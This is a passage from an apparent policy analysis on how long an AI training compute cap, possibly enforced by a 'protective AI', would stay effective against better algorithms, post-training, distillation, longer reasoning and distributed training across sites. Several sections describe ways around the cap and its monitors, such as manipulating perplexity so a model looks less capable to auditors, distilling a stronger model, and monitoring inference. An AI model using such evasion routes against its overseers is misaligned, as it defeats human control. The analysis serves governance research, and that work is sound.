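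Scher distinguishes how fast developers catch up with an existing ability from how fast better methods advance the frontier. Catching up is probably faster, because developers can distil the leading model and already know the goal is achievable. Which rate matters for a cap depends on whether a model with the dangerous ability already exists. If one was built before the cap, developers below the cap can copy the ability, and a g of 20 or more seems realistic. If no existing model has the ability, they have no model to learn it from, and a lower g is more plausible.

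The protective AI could become that teacher. If it is the only model trained far above the cap and the public can query it, developers could train smaller models on its answers. Its makers would have to restrict access, or at least watch for bulk queries. A system that only reads meters and training logs would reveal much less.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

All the lifetimes in the table are based on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. If the savings are much smaller in small runs, a cap could last considerably longer.

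Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, including the change from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models. The total gain was still below 100-fold after they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they couldn't test. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

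The missing gains may appear only in larger runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs at different sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. This happens when the newer design has a steeper scaling law. Suppose the loss, above the minimum that no model can avoid, falls as C⁻ᵃ for the old design and as C⁻ᵇ for the new one, where b is larger than a. The old design then needs an amount of compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match the new one, so the efficiency gain is

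gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 25 per cent larger than a, the gain grows as C^0.25, so a run with 10,000 times as much compute has ten times the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Two changes, the adoption of the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

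On this account, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from developers increasing their compute about fourfold a year. A cap would stop that growth. A total gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years is about 2.1-fold a year. If a cap eliminated the 88 per cent that depends on scale, the remaining gain would be roughly 1.1-fold a year, and a cap with a margin of 100 would last about 50 years.

That calculation is far too optimistic, because a compute cap doesn't stop developers from inventing a new design. If somebody found one that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, everyone could immediately use it in runs at the cap. MIRI's cap is also almost 80 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of thousands of times, so runs under the cap could be more than large enough to benefit.

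There are also reasons to doubt the extrapolation. Ho points out that none of the experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the trend would have to hold for several more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or post-training. AI abilities also improved in the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute, and better data seems to explain this more easily than scale does.

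The same invention yields smaller gains in small runs, which favours a low cap. But the gains are small only in runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 performs in 25 seconds, so no enforcer could police a cap at that level.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, which is one reason estimates of g vary so much. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. McCandlish wrote on X that they included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

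*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that McCandlish attributed many recent advances to better algorithms, not just more compute. He said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss highly capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic therefore now recommends 10²⁵ FLOPs. The change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains more efficiently.

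The disclosure gives only upper limits, so nobody can calculate g from it. It also may not cover the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But the disclosure does show that California's threshold, which lawmakers meant to mark the frontier, missed most of a leading developer's models within a year of taking effect.

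backslashN drew a much broader conclusion, that small unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, or may be already. The disclosure doesn't support that on its own. A total of 10²⁶ FLOP is still a hundred times MIRI's cap, and the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored perform only about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in two years of continuous running. Better methods would therefore have to cut the compute needed for such a model by a factor of about 250 before one small cluster could train it in that time. This would take about five years at g = 3, two years and five months at g = 10, or 16 months at g = 60, and less for the models that were well below 10²⁶ to begin with.

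The worry is reasonable, but it concerns the next few years. A treaty that takes two years to negotiate might take effect just as the clusters it exempts become able to train models like those of 2026. This matters little if such models are harmless, but if they are already close to dangerous, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fail soon after it started.

### Followers and leaders

Better methods help the protective AI as well as its rivals. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach an ability that only the largest developers had before. For instance, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 by 2021. The performance effect lets every developer do more with the same budget,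 so the largest developers move on to abilities that nobody had before.

When everyone gets the same improvements, the developer with the most compute stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, while older abilities spread to everyone else. A protective AI exempt from the cap would permanently be in the leader's position.

How far ahead the protective AI stays depends on whether its developers keep retraining it. Suppose they trained it with P FLOP and everyone else may use at most T. If they never update it, developers at the cap match it after log(P ÷ T) ÷ log(g) years, the same formula as before with P in place of R. A protective AI trained with 10²⁶ FLOP under MIRI's cap would lose its lead after about four years at g = 3, two at g = 10, or a little over one at g = 60. Goertzel's Nanny would be in roughly this situation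 because it is inhibited from improving itself rapidly.

If its developers retrain the catastrophe-blocking AI with the latest methods, it keeps its hundredfold advantage in compute, and its rivals stay about as many years behind as before. But the upgrades would have to be frequent, because at g = 10, two years without one would use up the whole lead. Each upgrade also raises the problem of who can approve a stronger version of the strongest AI in the world.

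Today's leaders have a much smaller lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best commercial models, by looking up when a commercial model had first matched each downloadable model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

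If compute were the only difference between leaders and followers, a lag of 93 days would correspond to a 1.8-fold difference in training compute at g = 10, and less than a threefold difference even at g = 60. A strict cap could therefore give a protective AI a much longer lead than any company has now. However, Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead is probably longer than the measured one. Followers catch up by buying more chips, learning from the leaders' models and finding better algorithms, and a cap would limit only the chips.

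Some evidence suggests that limits on compute produce shorter delays than people expect. In March 2024, CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* projected that developers without access to better chips would stay two to three years behind the frontier if better algorithms remained widely available. Moonshot, which works under US export controls, is about three months behind. This isn't a clean test of a compute limit, since smugglers have brought advanced chips into China and the controls don't limit how many older chips a company may combine. Still, it would be unwise to rely on a cap to provide the full lead that the formula suggests.

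Even a long lead protects people only against dangers that a more capable AI can stop. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their models for defence, for example to find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The protective AI would have time to prepare, because it would gain each dangerous ability before any model trained at the cap. But Pilz and colleagues also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may strongly favour the attacker. In the earlier example, a model can help someone make a pandemic pathogen after 10²⁵ FLOP of training, so a cap of 10²⁴ has a margin of 10. At g = 10, training such a model becomes legal after a year, however capable the protective AI is by then.

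A lead can also lose its value when extra ability stops mattering. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so better ones are hardly more useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and note that it lets followers catch up. Once a model is good enough to guide someone through making a pathogen, the protective AI gets no advantage from being able to design a better pathogen.

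### Whether a cap slows the search for better algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a cap might lower g as well as limiting what developers can do with it. To study how much compute past innovations had required, Peter Barnett of MIRI listed 36 pre-training improvements used by the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). For each improvement, Barnett used the original publication to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the combined speed of the chips. Barnett then counted how many of the improvements would have fitted under various limits.

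About half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, half the size of the clusters that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and researchers only had to check that they worked. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a large model between chips, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

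The Transformer, the most important innovation on the list, was also one of those that took the least compute to develop. All the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The study underestimates how much compute innovation takes, for several reasons. Publications rarely mention failed experiments, so researchers probably used more compute than they reported. They often tested an idea on a large scale only in later work, which the estimates leave out. Barnett also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not examine post-training. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test, so even the innovations that exceeded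 the limits might have been possible.

The number of innovations is also a poor measure of their value. If the other half had produced nearly all the gains, losing it would slow progress a great deal. The Transformer is some evidence against this because it took little compute, but inventing it was only part of the work. Researchers also had to discover that its advantage grows with scale, which experiments under a low cap might never have shown. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a research team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues likewise think that limits on compute could keep researchers from recognising their best ideas.

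These findings are compatible. A cap would probably still let people invent new designs but make it harder to learn which ones are worth using. This would slow progress most when a new method looks no better than the old one in small runs. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow tests thousands of times larger than those in the Transformer paper.

The effect of a cap may grow, because researchers are using more compute over time. Barnett found that the compute used to develop each innovation, excluding those that needed almost none, rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. But this figure covers all the experiments for one innovation, whereas MIRI's cap applies to each training run. A research group could divide 10²⁴ FLOP into a hundred runs of 10²² FLOP each, all well below the cap.

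AI systems may instead raise g. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. A cap on training doesn't limit how many copies of an existing model people run as researchers. If a cap has a margin of 100 and g is 10 in the first year, but automated research raises it to 100 in the second, the cap fails after a year and a half instead of two.

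Limiting research without limiting compute would not solve the problem either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the dependence of algorithmic gains on scale as moderate evidence that such limits would be ineffective, since developers could get more from existing methods by training larger models. A compute cap would prevent that, so limits on research would work better if combined with a cap.

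### Lowering the cap every year

The enforcer could keep the safety margin from shrinking by dividing the cap by g every year. Yudkowsky's proposed ceiling works this way, and MIRI's treaty would allow it.

An annual cut has to allow for the coming year's progress. At g = 10, a cap that is only just safe on 1 January is ten times too high by 31 December, so the enforcer would have to start each year with a safety margin of at least a factor of 10. More frequent cuts need a smaller margin and so block fewer safe runs. With monthly cuts, the starting margin is only about 1.2 at g = 10 and 1.4 at g = 60. Governments would struggle to agree on a new number every month, but an AI enforcer could follow a schedule that people had approved in advance.

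Such a schedule soon reaches very small runs. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap and the time one H100 would need to reach it at 40 per cent of peak speed are as follows:

| g | Cap after two years | Time on one H100 | Cap after four years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.8 years | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 1 year |
| 10 | 10²² FLOP | 9.5 months | 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 days |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 8 days | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3 minutes |

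At g = 3, the cap remains somewhat practical for about four years. At g = 10, the enforcer would have to know by then what every AI chip had been doing for the past three days. At g = 60, the calculation implies that someone could train a dangerous model in three minutes on one chip, which is hard to believe. Long before that, progress would probably slow or reach the minimum compute that any method would need. But the enforcer could not safely stop lowering the cap until it knew that this had happened.

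The enforcer would also struggle to know how fast to lower the cap. Published estimates of g differ by a factor of 20, and they describe models that developers have already released. If the enforcer assumes g = 3 when the true figure is 10, the margin shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 every year, and a 100-fold margin lasts less than four years. If it assumes 10 when the true figure is 3, it forbids more and more harmless training.

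The enforcer could measure progress directly by training models at the current cap with the best methods it knows and testing whether they are dangerous. A protective AI that inspects training code worldwide would be well placed to do this. The tests would show how much of the margin was left, unless people had hidden better methods from the inspectors. They would also make the enforcer the best-informed AI developer in the world, and if the margin was already gone, testing would create a dangerous model.

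A limit on loss might need less adjustment than a limit on compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to train models past certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. When a better pre-training method lets a smaller run reach the same loss, the same limit applies, so nobody has to estimate g. An enforcer could measure a model's loss on a fixed, secret collection of text during training and pause the run if the loss fell below the limit.

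Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in response. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only what a model learns in pre-training, so it misses abilities that developers add afterwards. The enforcer would also need access to the model to measure loss, whereas it can estimate compute from chips and electricity. A loss limit could therefore supplement a compute cap at sites that inspectors already monitor, but it would not help them find hidden runs.

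If the threshold is lowered too late, developers may already have legally trained a dangerous model and copied it, and the enforcer then has to control who runs it. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at some point if efficiency kept rising, for example when a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. He thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need to restrict some AI research as well.

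## Capability gains that a cap on training runs does not count

Even a cap adjusted for better algorithms would miss some gains, because developers can get more out of a model without starting a new large run. They can post-train it, let it reason for longer, train a smaller model on its outputs, or run many copies of it with software tools.

### Post-training an existing model

Post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities with a small fraction of the compute originally used to train it. In 2025 Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind analysed reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem in many steps before answering. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI had probably built on it. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50 to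 95 per cent on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the same amount of additional pre-training would barely have changed the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer on each question rather than from the extra training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which implies that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took nearly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about seven times what MIRI's treaty would allow for post-training, so inspectors could object. A single cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on total training compute would have allowed the model both before and after reinforcement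 learning.

Those figures are for 2025, when compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the midpoints of those ranges, reasoning training that starts with a tenth of pre-training's compute would catch up in about five months, so growth at that rate could not last long.

By 2026 some developers were using more compute for post-training than for pre-training. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources, much as pre-training had by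 early 2023. This helps an enforcer, since post-training on that scale needs clusters that inspectors can find. But the early gains from post-training take less compute, and a rival may not need the later ones.

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training. Pre-training has since picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed collection of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A cap on large runs therefore still restricts something developers want, though it would have done little to stop OpenAI's progress in those 18 months.

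### Longer reasoning

A developer can also spend more compute on each answer. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

when the attempts are independent. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 95 per cent chance of solving it in 3,000. If the model has 100 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 3,000 attempts take 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One H100 could do that in about four hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed, or perhaps a day or two at the lower efficiency typical of inference.

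A cap on training runs does not count the compute a model uses to answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. If the real tradeoff is anywhere near that favorable, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop the first model and allow the second.

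Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one. An attacker can check whether a program for breaking into a computer works by running it on a copy of the target computer, but testing a pathogen design takes a laboratory and weeks of work. So repeated attempts may be more useful to a rival trying to hack the protective AI than to one helping to start a pandemic.

Cost also limits the use of long reasoning. Epoch AI points out that a company must pay for long reasoning again on every task, but can spread the cost of training over all its users. This matters to a company with millions of customers, but an attacker who needs only one working attack pays for the reasoning once.

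### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student on them, but most rules count only the last step. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gives the example of Llama 4, whose small and medium models Meta trained with help from a much larger one called Behemoth. Microsoft relied unusually heavily on synthetic data to train phi-4, and generating that data took compute equal to about a quarter of the model's pre-training budget. The Chinese developer Moonshot used models to generate not just text but whole training environments for Kimi K2, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Counting the FLOP in the student's training run includes very little of this work.

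Outsiders can also distil a model if they can query it. Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, training a model of 100 billion parameters on all of them would take about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a sixth of MIRI's post-training limit. The 16 H100s that the treaty leaves unmonitored could do this training in four weeks.

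Stricter counting rules help less when a company distils another company's model than when it distils its own. The student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, and has a strong incentive to hide where the data came from.

A cap reduces distillation indirectly, because it stops developers from making stronger teacher models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this argument for slowing American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*, saying that Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. The argument doesn't apply to strong models that already existed when the cap began.

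### Many copies and better tools

Software around a model can add abilities without using any training compute. Claude Code, for instance, gives Anthropic's Claude access to external tools and databases, which makes it far better at programming than the model alone. OpenAI's o3 also scored substantially higher in Epoch AI's comparison when it could use tools.

Running many copies of a model mainly adds speed. The cluster of 10,000 H100s that could train a model of 100 billion parameters in two to three weeks could also run that model at about 5 million tokens a second, assuming the chips reach a tenth of their peak speed during inference. That is enough for 100,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. Each copy is no more capable than the original, and many tasks don't divide neatly among copies. But when a harmful project can be divided, the copies can finish it sooner, which leaves the protective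 AI less time to notice and stop it.

### Models that already exist

Developers may need tens of thousands of chips to train a model but only a handful to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three of them can hold the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. A trillion-parameter model fits on 13 if its owner stores each parameter in one byte, as many do, so the largest cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored could hold it. The largest of the 19 models tested in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* had a trillion parameters and fitted on the team's own machine. Ivanov had to leave out one larger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

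If a developer trained a dangerous model before the cap and kept its parameters private, an enforcer could at least demand that the developer lock them away or destroy them, but could never be sure that nobody had copied them. If the developer published them, they cannot be recalled. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. Each month that a cap is delayed therefore makes roughly another month of progress in hacking ability permanently available to anyone with the hardware to run such models.

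Using these abilities also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, which is separate from g, the yearly fall in the compute needed for training. If the cost of use keeps falling 13-fold a year, an attack that takes $100,000 of inference today would take about $7,700 next year and $600 the year after. Some of the saving comes from new, smaller models that match older ones, and developers could keep training many of those below the cap.

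The protective AI's designers would have to assume that people will keep using any published model, with whatever post-training and tools they later add. If the protective AI can't withstand these enhanced models, the cap has come too late to help.

### AI research without a large run

The final training run, which produces the finished model, is a small part of the work behind it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, over periods from mid-2024 to late 2025, are 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference for its products in 2025. If the 2024 share still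 held, final training runs used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute that year.

AI systems may be doing a growing share of AI research. They read papers, write code, propose changes to training methods and interpret results. This work is all inference, so a cap on training runs does not count it. The cap does limit the size of the experiments these systems can run, but Barnett's list of past innovations suggests that many useful ideas need only small experiments.

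The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considers it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Such a system could most likely go on to build still smarter ones. The group is unsure how much better pre-training would need to be for this. If existing models are already good enough, a cap on new large runs would not prevent the most important step, which is building the superhuman AI researcher.

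An AI that could never defeat the protective AI or design a pathogen might still be a dangerous rival, because it might find a way to train one that could while staying within the limit. If the cap is meant to hold for decades, it has to keep out automated researchers as well as attackers. That requires a much lower cap and some control over what people use existing models for. Sam McCandlish similarly wants regulators' rules to take account of what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research, as well as the size of single runs, IT之家 reports.

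### Limits on perplexity

The loss limit that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed would leave training compute alone and restrict how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of n places in a test text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

and the loss is the exponent. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the thing to track.

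A perplexity limit accounts for better pre-training methods but, as Kaplan objects, not for what post-training adds. Anthropic's own models show how large that gain can be. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The test settings varied, so the exact gaps mean little, but GPT-4.5 would have counted as the more dangerous of the two under a limit on loss.

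Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Using 19 downloadable reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, he fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) came without better perplexity. At that slower rate, two years' worth of progress would take a little under four years. It would probably take less in practice, since developers who could no longer improve pre-training would move their money and staff to post-training. Kaplan also worries about this shift, because heavier reinforcement learning may bring its own safety problems.

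Developers could also manipulate a model's perplexity to make it look less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would spot that trick at once. Changing how a model divides text into tokens, or training it to predict several tokens together, would be harder to judge, since a developer might have honest reasons for either. Auditors would have to read training code and data and try to draw out hidden abilities.

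Larsen and colleagues describe another drawback, which they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody could fully use under the limit, and a thief, or a government that left the agreement, could apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as one part of a larger scheme, and they value even a temporary delay. But a protective AI would gain much less from the delay if it lost its lead as soon as the limit lapsed.

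Perplexity also doesn't show where the danger starts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response to OpenAI's graph, which was that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. An enforcer that switched from FLOP to perplexity would have a better measure of pre-training but would still have to guess where to set the limit.

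### Limits on research compute

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the compute that companies use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve AI abilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. A company could use no more than, say, 15 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that such a limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

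This limit covers most of what a training cap misses inside a company, including post-training, experiments, synthetic data and the inference used by AI researchers. It does not cover people outside the company who run published models.

A limit set as a percentage of a company's computing power would also have to work alongside a cap on single runs to be reliable enough for a protective AI. The percentage slows a large company down but sets no ceiling on what it can build. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. Fifteen per cent of that is about 260,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach MIRI's cap in under three hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days.

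The accounts would also have to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer version on the project's website, admit that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, and think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. If that meant 6 per cent of OpenAI's chips, the auditors could lose track of more than 100,000 H100s. An error that large may be tolerable for pacing a whole industry, but it would make the accounts useless for stopping one forbidden run.

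Someone must also decide which work improves AI abilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to define perfectly and would rather restrict harmless work than miss harmful work. The simplest definition they consider covers everything an AI company does. They reject it because they want companies to have compute left for safety research and for customers, but it shows how broad such a limit can become, and a cautious enforcer would have reason to prefer it.

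*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from capability research delays every later AI system, so customers lose services they would have had. In the baseline version, taking the extra safety compute from customers instead cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and the model includes only one company, so it leaves out the benefit of holding back a rival.

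Another approach restricts which AI models a company can use for research, either to models at least several months old or to models no more capable than a fixed level. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think limits on research compute are about as good as this approach or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. For a long-lasting cap, a fixed level looks more useful than an age rule, which lets the permitted models improve every month. But a fixed level is no easier to enforce. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every such rule needs a verified account of all a company's compute, because otherwise the company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

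### Monitoring inference

Monitoring how models are used is the only measure that deals directly with models that already exist. A provider could look for attempts to plan an attack, bulk queries that suggest distillation, or thousands of copies working on a new training method. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards inside it.

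Monitoring the leading companies would leave most of the hardware uncovered. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Cloud providers could monitor much of the rest, but an attacker can spread requests across many accounts, and someone running a published model on a private machine sends no requests to any provider.

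A monitor with a tenth as many parameters as the model it watches adds only about 10 per cent to the compute if it reads every token once. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem, because people's queries reveal their illnesses, legal troubles and political opinions, whereas a training run reveals a developer's secrets. An AI could read the queries without showing them to any human, which might make the intrusion easier to accept. But protecting a rule about a few thousand computers would still involve giving the enforcer a view into the lives of a billion people.

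States could instead check the work on each other's chips without reading it, but the tools for this are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools existed. A shutdown would stop AI researchers and long reasoning in large data centres, but not a trillion-parameter model running on 16 chips in somebody's basement. It would also cut off every hospital, school and business that depends on those data centres.

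## Training one model across many separate sites

A model that runs on 16 chips in a basement still takes thousands of chips to train in a reasonable time. A compute cap depends on those chips being in one place, where an enforcer can find them. Developers have a technical reason to keep them together, but newer training methods have weakened it.

### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes its own share of a batch of data and calculates adjustments to the model's parameters. The groups then average their adjustments, apply the result to every copy, and start on the next batch. They may do this several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer. No group can start the next batch until the slowest one has sent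 its adjustments, so a single slow link leaves all the other chips idle.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the data exchanges that standard training requires. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in the standard way over links with a typical household's upload speed would take about 5,000 years for the exchanges alone. The links inside a modern data centre are thousands of times as fast, which is why developers pay to put their chips in one building.

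### How sites can train with little communication

The best-known way around the problem is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It lets the copies of the model differ for a while:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for many steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
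3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these changes, update the shared model, and begin the next round from it.

If θ is the shared value of a parameter at the start of a round, and θₘ is its value at site m at the end, the average change over M sites is

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θₘ − θ)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites finish the round with 0.90, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.96. The average change is −0.07, so simple averaging gives a new shared value of 0.93. DiLoCo also adds part of the change from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum, so changes in the same direction build up. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked much better than simple averaging.

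Exchanging updates once every 500 steps means sending about a five-hundredth as much data. That would reduce Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to about ten, which is still too long. Later methods therefore also compress the updates and send them while the chips keep working.

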